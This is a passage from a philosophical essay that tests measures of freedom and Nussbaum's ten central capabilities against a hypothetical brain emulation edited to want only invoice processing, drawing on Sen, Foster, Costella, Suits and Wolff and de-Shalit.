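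Berlin's supporters could extend his argument by pointing out that if unwanted options are worthless, a master could make slavery harmless to his slave by editing his desires. Few people would accept that conclusion. This is a more serious challenge to the first premise, but much of what repels us about the case is unrelated to unused options. The master owns another person, has tampered with his mind and is profiting from it. The philosopher Ian Carter, whom Costella quotes, warns that calling such a state freedom risks "masking important forms of oppression", which is also mainly a worry about what the master has done.

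In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010), the economist James Foster distinguishes complaints of this kind from complaints about missing options. He imagines a graduate called Jill who becomes a teacher. Perhaps her society had removed engineering from her choices because she is a woman, or perhaps people in her village had pressed her to adopt a local chieftain's preferences. Either way, something went wrong in the process that led her to teaching, even if she would have become a teacher anyway.

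We can set the process aside by considering a case without a master. Suppose a stroke permanently takes away a man's interest in everything except his stamp collection, and later a flood washes away the only road to the concert hall. Nobody has wronged him. Some people would still say that the flood made his life a little worse, but this is much less obvious than the harm slavery does to a slave. Berlin's example therefore shows that contentment is not freedom, but it doesn't explain what makes an unwanted option valuable.

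### Three ways to measure a set of options

The simplest measure values a set of options *S* by the best option in it:

*V*(*S*) = max *u*(*x*), for all *x* in *S*

The best-option measure, which economists call indirect utility, values a set of options at the highest *u*(*x*) in the set, where *u*(*x*) is how much the person values option *x*. If Jill likes civil engineering best of twenty careers, a choice among all twenty is worth no more to her than an offer of civil engineering alone. The measure comes close to formalizing the objector's first premise, since an option that a person will pass over adds nothing.

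The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked instead how much freedom of choice a set offers. They proved that anyone who accepts three axioms has to rank sets by counting the options, a principle they themselves call naive. Foster sets out the axioms, which in plain words are:

- Any two sets that contain only one option offer equal freedom.
- Two options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
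- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change how they rank.

These axioms imply that freedom depends only on the number of options. A worker that can only do its task and one that can only make music are equally free by the first axiom. The third axiom implies that they remain equally free if we give both of them friendship, and repeating this step shows that any two sets with the same number of options offer equal freedom. The second axiom implies that task and music together offer more freedom than the task alone, and the third implies that this remains true when we add study to both sides. Every extra option therefore adds to freedom, whatever the option is.

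The objector can simply reject the second axiom, which assumes that a second option always adds freedom, however little anyone wants it. Foster shows that if the axiom required only that an extra option not reduce freedom, the axioms would also permit a ranking on which every set offers the same amount of freedom. The theorem therefore cannot show that unwanted options count for something, because it assumes they do.

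Sen also objects to counting, but because three dreadful options offer less freedom than three good ones. In an example that Foster bases on Sen's work, one person can choose between "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another between "bad", "awful" and "dismal". If we only count options, they are equally free. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a tenth brand of washing powder matters much less than a vote. It also says that eliminating malaria increases people's capability without giving them more options, since they can no longer choose to live with malaria around them.

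Many people nevertheless seem to measure freedom by the number of options. In an experiment reported in *Freedom counts*, Ferreira et al. asked participants in several countries to compare sets of options as spectators. An overwhelming majority valued freedom intrinsically, and a large majority used some rule based on size to rank how much freedom the sets offered. Their rankings of the same sets for welfare varied much more. This supports Sen's distinction between the amount of freedom and its contribution to well-being, but it does not show whether people would value freedom for someone who could never want to use it.

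Later, in 1998, Pattanaik and Xu proposed excluding dreadful options by counting only those that a reasonable person might rank first. No reasonable person would rank "dismal" first, so it isn't counted. Music is counted even if the worker has no interest in it, because plenty of reasonable people would rather make music than do anything else.

### A worked example

Suppose the human original values her task (invoices) at 6, music at 7, friendship at 8 and study at 5. After the edit, the worker values the task at 10 and everything else at 0. Suppose also that a reasonable person could rank any of the four first, though this may be doubtful for the task. The table compares the measures as the company opens and closes options.

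| Situation | Best option | Number of options | Options best under a reasonable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit, all four open | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| After the edit, all four open | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| After the edit, only the task open | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| After the edit, everything open except the task | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The edit raises the best-option measure from 8 to 10. The measure stays at 10 when the company closes music, friendship and study, and would stay there if the company closed a thousand other options. Under both ways of counting, closing those three lowers the total from 4 to 1.

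The rise from 8 to 10 assumes that the numbers before and after the edit are on the same scale. This is a large assumption, and the worker's choices cannot establish it. They show that it puts the task first, but it would make the same choices if the task were worth 1 to it instead of 10. Without a common scale, we cannot say that the edit improved anything. We can still say that the best-option measure stays the same when the other options close, because the figures before and after they close both come after the edit.

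The last row of the table shows a problem with counting options. A worker that can sing, make friends and study but cannot work on invoices has three options and wants none of them. Both counts rank it above the confined worker, which can do the one thing it loves. Few people would want to use a measure that implies an owner should, for the worker's sake, choose the three unwanted options over the one it loves.

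Combining the value of the best option with the number of options avoids the worst results. Foster describes several such combinations by Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu. One compares best options first and uses the number of options only to break ties. That is enough to make closing music, friendship and study a loss, because the best option is worth 10 either way and four options are better than one. The confined worker still ranks above the human original, though. Another rule compares the number of options first and ranks the original higher. A more cautious rule ranks one set above another only when it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Under this rule, closing the options is also a loss, but the original and the confined worker cannot be ranked against each other.

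Sen's 1991 ranking, as Foster presents it, compares two sets by pairing the best option in one with the best in the other, the second best with the second best, and so on. The original's options, worth 8, 7, 6 and 5, cannot be ranked against the worker's, worth 10, 0, 0 and 0, because the worker's first option is better and the other three are worse. Closing three of the worker's options counts as a loss because it leaves their places empty, but by the same reasoning, adding a "dismal" option to a good one counts as a gain. Foster notes that Sen later tried to avoid such results by calling a set strictly freer only if it is better in every place, including the first. On this version, the worker is not strictly freer with four options than with one, since the best option is worth 10 in both cases. Sen's formal rankings therefore do not settle whether the worker loses anything.

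### Preferences the worker could come to have

Whether the reasonable-preference count falls when the company closes the other options depends on whose preferences are reasonable. Costella lists several answers from economists and philosophers, including the preferences a person could hold in future and those that a large enough share of her society holds. If we use society's preferences, the count falls from 4 to 1 for every version of the worker. If we use the worker's possible future preferences, the indifferent worker's count still falls, but the fixed worker's stays at 1 because it would only ever rank the task best.

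Constanze Binder's proposal gives a similar result. She derives reasonable preferences from a person's own deeper values or identities, which Costella thinks would be hard to discover in practice. The worker's engineers might know its values exactly, but if they have left it with only one, it has only one reasonable preference. Closing the options then counts as a loss to the fixed worker only if the count includes other people's preferences, and anyone who includes them has to explain why what other people enjoy should affect what an option is worth to this worker.

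In ordinary cases, people's uncertainty about their own preferences provides a better reason. If Jill has not decided whether she prefers teaching or engineering, she gains by having both on offer. In Kenneth Arrow's version of this idea, described by Foster, each possible preference has a probability, and we average the value of the best available option under each preference, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the indifferent worker has a one in ten chance of coming to value music at 12 and its task at 6, and otherwise will go on valuing the task at 10. With both available, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2. With only the task, it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Removing music therefore lowers the expected value by 0.6, or by 6*p* if *p* is the chance that the worker will change, which is zero for the fixed worker.

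Other options also protect most people if they lose their favourite. A violinist who injures her hand may be glad that she can still teach. But if the company ran out of invoices, a worker edited to want only invoice work would get no comfort from being able to join a choir.

*Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) describes the philosopher's proposal that when weakness of will makes an option hard for someone to choose, the option can belong to that person's set to a degree. Suppose we score that degree from 0 to 1 and add up the scores. An indifferent worker with its task at 1 and three other options at 0.8 each has 3.4 options, and 1 after the company closes those three. If the fixed worker's other options score 0, it has one option both before and after. The engineer's edit would then have taken the others away, and the company would have taken nothing more when it later cancelled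 the worker's Sundays.

### Nussbaum on idle capabilities

Nussbaum rejects the tradition in economics that values a set of options by its best use. She writes that options are freedoms and that freedom has intrinsic value. But she concedes that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people never used them and slept all their lives. It would be odd to call a society good for giving many capabilities to people who never woke up.

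The worker falls between the cases she has in mind. Her concession is about people who never function in any way, so it does not literally apply to a worker who is awake and uses one of its capabilities all day. But that doesn't seem to be enough reason to set the concession aside. If the sleepers woke once a year to eat a biscuit, they would no longer fit that description, but they would still make no use of their freedom of the press.

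Applying Nussbaum's concession to each capability separately instead would be too broad, because any capability a person never uses would count as idle. A lifelong atheist may never use her freedom to worship, but Nussbaum does not think a government could take it away without any loss to the atheist, who could still come to believe. Nussbaum says that capabilities are important, in a sense, because of how they "may lead to functionings". The atheist's freedom to worship and the indifferent worker's free Sunday may still do so, but the fixed worker's free Sunday cannot.

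On this reading, a capability is idle when it could never lead to a functioning, and the fixed worker's other capabilities are idle. This goes beyond anything Nussbaum wrote about altered minds. The reading fits the cases of the sleepers and the atheist, but it conflicts with her statement that freedom has intrinsic value, since something valuable in itself should not need even the possibility of use. A defender of the worker's options could accept that statement and treat the sleepers as a special case, but would then have to explain what is good about a concert hall in a city where nobody can ever want to hear music.

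Intrinsic value brings a logical difficulty as well. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* sets out five conditions that seem to hold if freedom of choice is valuable in itself:

- A choice has some intrinsic value if rational people may differ over which option is best.
- Adding an option that every rational person must rank below the others does not increase the value.
- Adding an option never reduces it.
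- A set with only one option offers no valuable freedom of choice.
- If one set offers at least as good freedom of choice as a second, and the second as a third, then the first offers at least as good freedom as the third.

The five cannot all be true. Suppose that rational people differ over whether music or friendship is better, but would all prefer some third life to either. The third life on its own offers no valuable choice, and adding music and friendship does not create one, because everyone ranks them lower. But music and friendship without the third life do offer a valuable choice, and adding the third life cannot make that choice less valuable. So the set of all three would have to both offer a valuable choice and not offer one.

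The simplest version of the reasonable-preference count violates the condition that extra options never reduce the value. Adding the third life lowers the count from 2 to 1, because nobody would now put music or friendship first. Clemens Puppe and Yongsheng Xu avoid this by combining the two sets being compared, finding the options that matter in the combined set, and counting how many of them each original set contains. But their method ranks the third life on its own above a choice between music and friendship, which is a strange result for a measure of freedom.

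The paradox means that "freedom has intrinsic value" cannot be a complete theory, and anyone who appeals to that claim on the worker's behalf has to decide which of the five conditions to drop. It does not show that the worker's options are worthless, because many rational people would not prefer invoices to music and friendship.

### Saying no to the choir

Unchosen options might instead be valuable because of what a person does by turning them down. Sen suggests that choosing may itself be an important functioning. He also proposes describing functionings in more detail, so that choosing *x* from a set *S* (*x*/*S*) differs from choosing *x* from a smaller set *T* (*x*/*T*). For example, a person can fast only when food is available. Similarly, doing invoices when one could be singing differs from doing invoices when there is nothing else to do, and the company's decision to cancel free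 Sundays would make the first impossible.

But the comparison with fasting is weak. Sen writes that there can be no self-denial when there is nothing to sacrifice, and the worker sacrifices nothing it values by missing choir practice. His other example is a man who chooses to read *The Times* but might refuse to if the government banned every other newspaper. The fixed worker would keep working on its invoices whatever the company banned. Sen also mentions Aristotle's view that the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose. The fixed worker works voluntarily, but whether it chooses to work depends on whether other options are open to it.

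Carter and Thomas Hurka both argue that having options lets a person reject the ones she does not want, and Costella reports that philosophers often treat this as a precondition of agency. A nurse who could have been a lawyer or a baker has also decided against law and baking, so she has decided much more than someone who was offered only one job. Carter also argues that freedom has value beyond that of the particular things one is free to do, partly because nobody knows in advance which of them will matter.

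Neither argument transfers easily to the fixed worker. Its refusal to sing reflects its engineer's decision rather than its own. The appeal to ignorance is weaker too, because the engineer knows what the worker will want for as long as it runs. People might still not know what would be good for the worker if that differs from what it wants, but the objector denies that it does. Also, rejecting a tenth brand of washing powder hardly makes anyone more of an agent, so a theory that bases the value of options on rejecting them has to say which ones are worth rejecting.

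Costella answers with T. M. Scanlon's idea that people express themselves by choosing. An option adds to a person's chances of self-expression if it meets three conditions. She must be able to compare it with her favourite, she must not be indifferent between the two, and it must be no worse than her favourite on at least one thing she cares about. Being beaten to death fails the last condition. A man can already express his love of life by living, and rejecting this option gives him no new way to do so.

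Her main example is Bob, who wants to be a doctor until a new government closes the medical schools, and then comes to prefer farming. If we count only his favourite options, he has one before the schools close and one after, so changing his mind seems to have made him as free as he was before. Costella replies that Bob still cares about what medicine offered, and has only changed how much weight he gives it. Medicine is still better than farming in some ways that matter to him, so turning it down would still express something. He therefore has two options that count before the schools close and one afterwards, whichever preference we use.

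If an editor has made the fixed worker care only about processing invoices, music is worse than invoices by every standard it has. Unlike Bob, it therefore loses no chance of self-expression when the choir is closed. Costella recognises a milder human version of this problem, in which a society has shaped what a person cares about. Her example is a woman in a conservative society who considers a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every way. Costella says that having the miniskirt available may add to the woman's freedom but not to her self-expression, and Costella's solution does not extend to such cases. The indifferent worker may be more like Bob, if some of what the original cared about has survived the edit.

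### Sen's four measures

Sen distinguishes well-being from agency, and within each he separates what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve, which gives four measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the capability approach's functionings represent well-being achievement and its capabilities represent well-being freedom. Agency achievement is success in reaching one's own goals, and agency freedom is the freedom to pursue them. The table applies all four measures to the fixed worker.

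| Measure | After the edit | After the company closes the other options |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being achievement | More joy and more work, but no music, friendship or study | No change, unless choosing is itself a functioning |
| Well-being freedom | Unchanged if its other options are still open; much lower if not | Falls, if the other options were still open |
| Agency achievement | Almost complete | No change |
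| Agency freedom | High for its present goal; low if it includes the freedom to take up new ones | No change for its present goal |

For most people, the four measures tend to rise and fall together. People want many of the things that are good for them, so achieving their goals usually improves their well-being. They also use a fair number of their options over a lifetime, so losing options usually means achieving less. The edit breaks both connections, because the worker's only goal has little to do with most of what its original needed, and the worker will never use most of its options.

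If the company takes away the invoices and leaves everything else, the worker has no agency achievement and no freedom to pursue the only thing it wants. Its well-being freedom falls much less, because it has lost only one kind of functioning. An owner who cared only about well-being freedom might therefore see little to regret.

The objector's first premise therefore in effect gives well-being freedom no weight of its own. Sen gives it some, so he must count closing options that really were open to the worker as a loss. But he does not say how large the loss is, and the reasons for calling it large, such as self-expression or a possible change of mind, do not apply to the fixed worker. The practical danger is that an owner could leave the loss unmentioned. After cancelling every free Sunday, the company could truthfully report that its workers were as happy as before, as successful in their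 goals, and as free to pursue them.

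## The edited worker against Nussbaum's ten capabilities

A company that reports only on its workers' happiness and success leaves out most of what Nussbaum would ask about. Her list of central capabilities mentions pleasant experiences in one clause, under senses, imagination and thought. Most of the other capabilities concern things like moving about freely, loving people, planning a life, voting and living alongside animals. Assuming for now that a list written for human beings applies unchanged to an emulation, some of the edited worker's shortfalls come from the edit and others from its owner. Several depend on whether the fixed worker, which can never come to want anything but its task, still has the options it will never take.

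### Practical reason

Nussbaum defines practical reason as being able to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on the planning of one's life. She adds that this entails protecting freedom of conscience and religious observance.

An invoice clerk plans all day. She decides which supplier to chase first, notices that two invoices have the same number, and works out whether to query a discount. All four versions of the edited worker can do this, probably better than the human original, since an editor would have little reason to damage the skill the company was paying for. But someone could be superb at this planning without ever asking whether invoices are worth devoting a whole life to. Nussbaum's definition of practical reason is about that question, since the part about conscience would make no sense if she meant only deciding the order of tasks at work.

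The indifferent worker can still reflect on its life. If it read a novel about a clerk who retires and regrets everything, it might brood on the book for a week and then ask for shorter hours. The stripped worker cannot do this, because the editor deleted its ability to think about anything except the task. The confined worker could perhaps think about its life while it works, as people on production lines do, but it has at most the internal capability, because its owner has left it no life outside the task to plan.

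The fixed worker is harder to classify. Asked whether a life spent on invoices is good, it can write a decent essay on both sides. It might even conclude that friendship matters more. People often judge that something is good without wanting it. A man may admit that exercise would improve his life, for example, and still have no desire to do any. The worker would then go back to its invoices, untroubled. Its reflection might be thoroughly critical, but it would not be part of planning a life, because no conclusion could change what the worker did.

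This suggests that the fixed worker lacks practical reason. But many people could never seriously doubt the religion they grew up in, and Nussbaum, who wants the state to respect them, would not call them deficient in practical reason. A devout farmer who could never leave her church can still ask what her faith requires of her, change her mind about the answer, marry or stay single, and sell the farm. Her reflection makes a difference to her life within the limits of her faith, while the fixed worker's affects only how it does the invoices. The difference is one of degree, but it seems large enough to put the worker below any threshold worth having.

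### Why practical reason and affiliation organize the rest

Nussbaum singles out two of the ten capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, which is living with other people and having their respect. She says these two organize the other eight and pervade them. Practical reason organizes the others because planning a life largely means choosing and ordering the activities they make possible. It pervades them because each is worse without it. Her example is people who are well nourished but have no say over their health and diet. Others look after them as if they were infants, which falls short of what human dignity requires.

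Affiliation likewise affects how the other capabilities should be provided. A health service that ignores patients' need for privacy, or an employment scheme that ignores how people treat each other at work, provides something useful without respecting the person as a social being. Affiliation also organizes the list because people decide public policy by deliberating together.

If the fixed worker has no practical reason, then on a severe reading of Nussbaum it lacks all ten capabilities, because it has none of them in a form that fits human dignity. Even if the company ran it on excellent hardware with nightly backups, it would be healthy only in the way a well-kept infant is. But taken literally, this reading makes the rest of the list useless for some of the people who most need it. Having enough to eat plainly matters to a woman who will never plan her own diet. Nussbaum allows for surrogates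 so that people with severe cognitive disabilities can have the same capabilities as everyone else.

On a milder reading, which fits better, the other capabilities can be present to varying degrees without practical reason, but each lacks something. An owner could not supply what is missing with better servers or a bigger garden.

### Affiliation, with people and with copies

Affiliation has two parts. One is being able to live with and toward others, which includes showing concern for them, taking part in various kinds of social life and imagining another person's situation. The other is what Nussbaum calls the social bases of self-respect, which people have when others treat them as dignified beings of equal worth, without humiliation or discrimination.

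Suppose an edited worker was copied from a woman whose brother calls it to say that his wife has left him. The worker understands him, remembers how he takes bad news, and can say what a kind sister would say. But it does not care what happens to him, and if he never called again, it would not wonder why. Whether it can "show concern" depends on whether showing concern takes more than the right words, and most brothers would think it does.

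The social bases of self-respect depend much less on what the worker wants, because they consist of how other people and the law treat it. A worker that was very proud of its work would still lack them if the company could sell it, and a worker could have them without ever thinking about its standing.

Nussbaum normally wants governments to provide opportunities and let people decide whether to use them, but she makes an exception for respect. She imagines the United States government giving every citizen a penny, which they can hand back to buy respectful treatment, and humiliating anyone who keeps it. She finds this unacceptable because nobody should have to opt in to respect. The edited worker would have no reason to hand back the penny, but on Nussbaum's view people would still owe it respect.

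A company with one good invoice worker would probably run a thousand copies of it, and each copy's only colleagues might be the other copies. Their similarity would not in itself prevent affiliation. Identical twins are often close, and the copies would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences. Copies of the indifferent worker might become friends, and if one had heard a choir and another had not, they would have something to talk about.

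Copies of the fixed worker could pass files to each other without error, and each could predict what the next would do by considering what it would do itself. This takes hardly any imagination, since their situations are nearly identical, and no concern for each other. If the company deleted copy 412, its neighbours would notice only a gap in the workflow. Nussbaum also asks for various forms of social interaction, and passing files is just one.

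The copies do somewhat better on self-respect. None of them ranks above another, and they have no grounds for discriminating against each other. But this equality holds only among the copies. Enslaved people have often treated each other with great respect without gaining the standing that their owners and the law denied them.

### Play, and whether joyful work counts

Nussbaum defines play as "being able to laugh, to play, to enjoy recreational activities". She expects some readers to ask why justice requires it, and she begins her answer with women who work a second day at home. This burden keeps them from looking for better jobs, taking part in politics, staying healthy and seeing friends, so a lack of leisure also deprives them of other capabilities. She then adds that play, and the free expansion of the imagination that comes with it, are part of what makes a life worthwhile, as well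 as a means to other things.

The point about exhausted women does not apply to a fixed worker that never tires and has its Sundays free, but the claim that play is part of a worthwhile life does, if it is true. An owner could accept that claim and reply that the worker plays all day, because it enjoys its work more than most people enjoy games.

One way to test this reply is to ask what makes something a game. In *What Is a Game?*, the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as trying to bring about a state of affairs using only the means that certain rules permit. The rules exclude more efficient means, and players accept them only because they make the activity possible. A golfer could get the ball into the hole more efficiently by carrying it there and dropping it in, but that wouldn't be playing golf. Suits contrasts games with work, which he treats as a technical activity in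 which people look for the most efficient means to their goal (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026).

Suppose the company offers the worker a tool that clears a day's invoices in a second. If the worker gladly accepts, it was working, but if it refuses because using the tool would be cheating, it was playing. A company would surely want a worker that accepts. Suits also points out that someone can break a rule in a technical task and still reach the goal, but someone who breaks the rules of a game cannot really win it. A worker that skips a step in the manual may still have paid the supplier. Suits's definition of playing a game does not depend on enjoyment, so a miserable professional golfer still counts as playing, and a clerk's work does not become a game because the clerk loves it.

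But a child splashing in a puddle is playing too, without any rules. Suits later gave a separate definition of play, as temporarily diverting resources from the practical purposes they mainly serve to something done for its own sake. By this definition, a clerk who folds invoices into paper boats is playing. The worker diverts nothing when it processes invoices, because the company has already committed its time to them, so it is not playing however much it loves the work. Philosophers have objected that it is unclear what doing something for its own sake amounts to, and that it seems odd that someone with no practical commitments could never play.

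If play requires only doing something for its own sake, the owner has a better case. *The Limits of Work* (Stephens 2022) allows that work can include activities people do for their own sake. Stephens counts an activity as work if somebody else could do it in one's place and still provide the product. Play for its own sake fails this test, since nobody can hire someone to do their playing for them. The company could replace the worker with ordinary software without its suppliers noticing, so the worker's hours are certainly work. They may also give the worker some of what other people get from play, but Stephens thinks work is an unreliable source of this good, especially when people have no choice about doing it.

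Even if we generously count the work as play, it is the only game the worker has. A woman who could play the card game patience but could never want to play anything else, or to stop, would have a very poor capability for play. She would also have little freedom to expand her imagination.

### The other seven capabilities

Nussbaum's first capability is life, which means being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length. The main threat to an emulation's life is that somebody will delete it or stop running it, and a company has a motive to do so when the work runs out. Nussbaum does not count a death as premature if the person's life is no longer worth living, but a company could not use that exception to justify shutting down a worker that loves every minute of its life.

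Bodily health includes nourishment and shelter. For an emulation, the equivalents might be electricity, reliable hardware and protection against corrupted data. It is less clear whether the edit is itself an illness, though doctors would investigate a human patient who suddenly lost interest in everything but work.

Bodily integrity covers freedom of movement, security against assault and choice about reproduction. An emulation may have only a simulated body, so the nearest thing to assault might be altering its mind without its consent. Nussbaum's comparison of rape with robbery suggests she would take this very seriously. Both damage the victim, but she writes that rape also invades a woman's inner life of thought and emotion and changes her relationship to herself. An unwanted edit does both of these things directly. Copying a worker without asking resembles taking away its choice about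 reproduction, although a fixed worker would agree to any number of copies if they got more invoices done.

Under senses, imagination and thought, Nussbaum includes education, freedom of expression, pleasant experiences, and enjoying or producing works "of one's own choice". The fixed worker still has its original's education and has more pleasure than anyone. It could write a poem on request, but the dispute over whether it could choose to sing also applies to whether it could choose to write one.

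The fixed worker does worst on emotions. Nussbaum defines this capability as being able to form attachments to people and things, to love, grieve and feel longing, gratitude and justified anger, and to develop emotionally without fear and anxiety getting in the way. The worker does better than any human on fear and anxiety, and it is attached to its invoices. But it cannot love the brother who still rings, or grieve if he dies. Loving and grieving, unlike singing, consist largely of wants, which the editor has removed. Even if the worker still has all the machinery of love, as a defender might say, nothing could ever set it off. This makes the worker different from a lonely man, who may have the same machinery but has yet to meet anyone he likes.

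The capability to live with concern for animals, plants and the natural world raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The worker could keep a garden alive if instructed to.

The political half of the last heading, control over one's environment, is taking an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life. The material half includes owning property, looking for work on an equal basis with others, and freedom from unwarranted search and seizure. A law that treated emulations as company property would take away all these rights at once, though the edit itself does not. A company that can read its worker's memory for quality control can also search that memory more thoroughly than police can search a house. If the law gave the fixed worker a vote, it would presumably support whichever party promised more of the work it was edited to want.

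Nussbaum ends this heading by saying that people should be able to work as human beings, exercising practical reason and forming meaningful relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. The edited worker has plenty of work, and processing invoices takes some judgment. But if practical reason means the same here as elsewhere on the list, employees also exercise it by asking what the job is for and deciding whether to stay. The fixed worker will report a faulty procedure, because this helps it process invoices, but it will never quit. Mutual recognition presumably requires workers to see each other as people with aims of their own, and the copies all have the same single aim.

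Many human jobs would fail this clause too. Stephens argues that both paid work and housework can stifle practical reason, and that people should have the choice to spend less of their lives on them. Even with that choice, the fixed worker could never want to work less.

The table gives verdicts for the fixed worker under two readings of what having a capability requires. It assumes that the company maintains the worker well and that the law protects the worker as fully as it protects a human employee, so the shortfalls come from the edit.

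| Capability | If skill and opportunity are enough | If the worker must also be able to choose the activity for its own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Met | Met |
| Bodily health | Met, unless the edit counts as an illness | Met, unless the edit counts as an illness |
| Bodily integrity | Met, if nobody can edit it again without its consent | Partly met: it is safe from assault, but it decides about copying only by what suits the invoices |
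| Senses, imagination and thought | Met | Partly met: it has education and pleasure, but cannot seek out art or ideas |
| Emotions | Not met | Not met |
| Practical reason | Met, as a skill in reasoning | Not met |
| Affiliation | Partly met: it has respect and understands others, but cannot care about them | Partly met: it has respect, but cannot seek anyone's company |
| Other species | Partly met: it can tend a garden, but cannot care about it | Not met |
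| Play | Met | Not met, or met for one activity if joyful work counts |
| Control over one's environment | Met | Partly met: it has its rights, but can use them only for the sake of invoices |

Nussbaum's threshold applies to each capability separately, so under either reading the worker falls below it by failing on emotions alone. A defender who wins the argument about singing still has to explain why being unable to love anyone is not a shortfall.

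### Why more joy cannot make up for the rest

The company might offer the worker more joy to make up for any missing capabilities. Nussbaum rules out such exchanges because she thinks the ten capabilities differ in kind. Extra health, for example, does not make up for a lack of friendship.

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, also denies that people's own valuations can settle what they are entitled to. Some motorcyclists might pay a great deal to ride without a helmet, and many citizens would pay very little for the right to vote, but Nussbaum regards only the vote as a basic entitlement. The fixed worker's valuations are even more lopsided, since it would pay any amount for another invoice to process and nothing for friendship.

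In *Disadvantage*, the political theorists Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) give a more detailed argument about money. If every disadvantage were a shortage of the same thing, and money could make up for some disadvantages, then enough money could make up for all of them. They think it sometimes cannot. Suppose it were cheaper to pay disabled people who cannot get to work than to make workplaces accessible, and those people preferred the payment. They would still lose the chance to develop skills, form relationships at work and see themselves as contributing to other people's lives, whether or not they were aware of the loss.

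Wolff and de-Shalit say that in such cases the money does not "discharge" the claim. If Smith spreads lies about Jones's private life, Jones has a claim to a public apology, which a payment does not discharge even if he would prefer a larger cheque. They also describe a young man who finished chemotherapy and discovered that his insurance covered him for a huge sum. He was very pleased and the money left him much better off, but it did not take away the pain and anxiety he had been through.

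The worker's joy resembles these payments. But Jones at least decides for himself that he prefers the cheque, whereas the company compensates the worker with joy and also gives it the preference for that compensation. More of something similar would not be enough either. For example, a thousand extra copies to work with will not replace a brother the worker has lost.

Wolff and de-Shalit accept that some readers will not share their intuitions. In *Nussbaum*, a utilitarian critique of her theory, Mark Stein finds considerable appeal in guaranteeing everyone a threshold level of each capability, but he considers her approach implausible where it diverges greatly from utilitarianism. The two might diverge greatly over the edited worker. If giving a million workers slightly more play meant taking away most of their joy, a utilitarian would call it a terrible trade, and it is hard to disagree.

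The rule against compensation does not by itself require this bargain. Nussbaum recognises tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone, but she holds that one option may still be clearly better than another. She could therefore agree that the company should leave the workers' joy alone and still insist that it owes them what they lack.

Nussbaum would also ask how to prevent such choices. Poor parents in India often had to choose between their children's schooling and the wages the children earned. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that more than made up for the lost wages. Poverty forced the choice on those parents, whereas an engineer created the conflict between the worker's joy and its other capabilities.

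### A worker whose task becomes obsolete

If the company's suppliers all adopted an electronic format that needs no processing, the invoices would stop. Until then, the fixed worker would have had more joy and success than almost anyone, but no assurance of keeping them.

Wolff and de-Shalit argue that people are disadvantaged when they cannot count on keeping what they have. Nussbaum adopts their idea of capability security, that people should be able to rely on having a capability in future as well as now. She applies it to Vasanti, the woman in Gujarat, who at first depended on a loan that her brothers could have called in at any time. A loan from SEWA, a women's organisation, made her more secure, because she could meet the payments and even save a little as long as she worked regularly.

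Wolff and de-Shalit picture a person's situation as a bar chart with one bar for each functioning. A bar's height shows how well the person is doing now, and its width shows her power to keep doing as well. For employment, a casual labourer has a thin bar and a tenured professor a very wide one. The fixed worker's bar for work is as tall as possible, but its width depends on whether there will still be invoicing to do.

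For most people, insecurity does harm before anything has gone wrong. They worry, they take second jobs in case the first one ends, and they put off marrying or having children, which Wolff and de-Shalit call planning blight. The edited worker escapes these harms because it has no fears and no other plans. But Nussbaum notes that security is objective, and that a government would not provide it by bewitching people into believing they were secure. An editor who removes the worker's fear of redundancy does something very similar.

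A risk to one functioning can also spread to others, as when someone who loses a job can no longer buy food. When the invoices stop, the worker loses its success and its joy, and its life is in danger because the company no longer has a reason to run it. The indifferent worker might take up something else, but neither the fixed worker nor the stripped worker has an alternative.

Wolff and de-Shalit are also concerned about people who have to endanger one functioning to protect another. They cite Sen's example of honey gatherers in the forests of Bengal, who risk their lives to feed their families. Tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. A worker that wants only invoices would take comparable risks without the pressure of poverty. It would agree at once to give up its backups if the company offered it extra invoices in exchange.

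The company could keep the worker busy with made-up invoices. This would preserve its joy if the editor had made it love the activity itself, but not if it wanted real suppliers to get their money and found out the invoices were fake. A company that pays for useless processing can stop whenever it likes, so the worker would depend on the company as Vasanti depended on her brothers for their loan. Editing the worker to love a new task would also restore its joy, but only until that task became obsolete too.

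### Arneson's objection

A person can lack several things on Nussbaum's list and still seem to have an excellent life. The view of well-being that the philosopher Richard Arneson sets out in *Description of Research* explains how. He thinks certain things are good for anyone who has them, probably including enjoyment, achievement, knowledge, love and friendship. The more of them a person has, the better her life goes. He favours a list without thresholds, so a life can be good overall without a minimum amount of friendship, for example. On this view, a brilliant mathematician with no friends and no interest in play could have a wonderful life, and the edited worker might too, given enough enjoyment and achievement.

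Arneson leaves open how much weight each good should have, so his view does not imply that the worker's life is good, and parts of it count against that conclusion. He denies that something has to appeal to a person to benefit her, so friendship could improve the worker's life even though the worker has no interest in it. A century of work on invoices may also not be much of an achievement.

Nussbaum's defenders usually reply that her list requires only capabilities and leaves people free not to use them. Nussbaum gives the example of the Amish, who believe that taking part in politics is wrong but support citizens' right to vote. She uses them to explain why a state should guarantee that right without making anyone use it. The mathematician may likewise be above every threshold, provided she could have had friends and could have played. Nussbaum can then agree with Arneson that the mathematician's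 life is going very well.

This reply works for the indifferent worker, as long as its owner respects it and leaves its options open. It fails for the stripped worker, which lacks the abilities, and for the confined worker, which lacks the opportunities. For the fixed worker, it covers play and politics only if something the worker can never choose still counts as an option, and it does not cover emotions at all. It also does not excuse anyone from treating a worker with respect, because Nussbaum requires actual respect, not just the chance of it.

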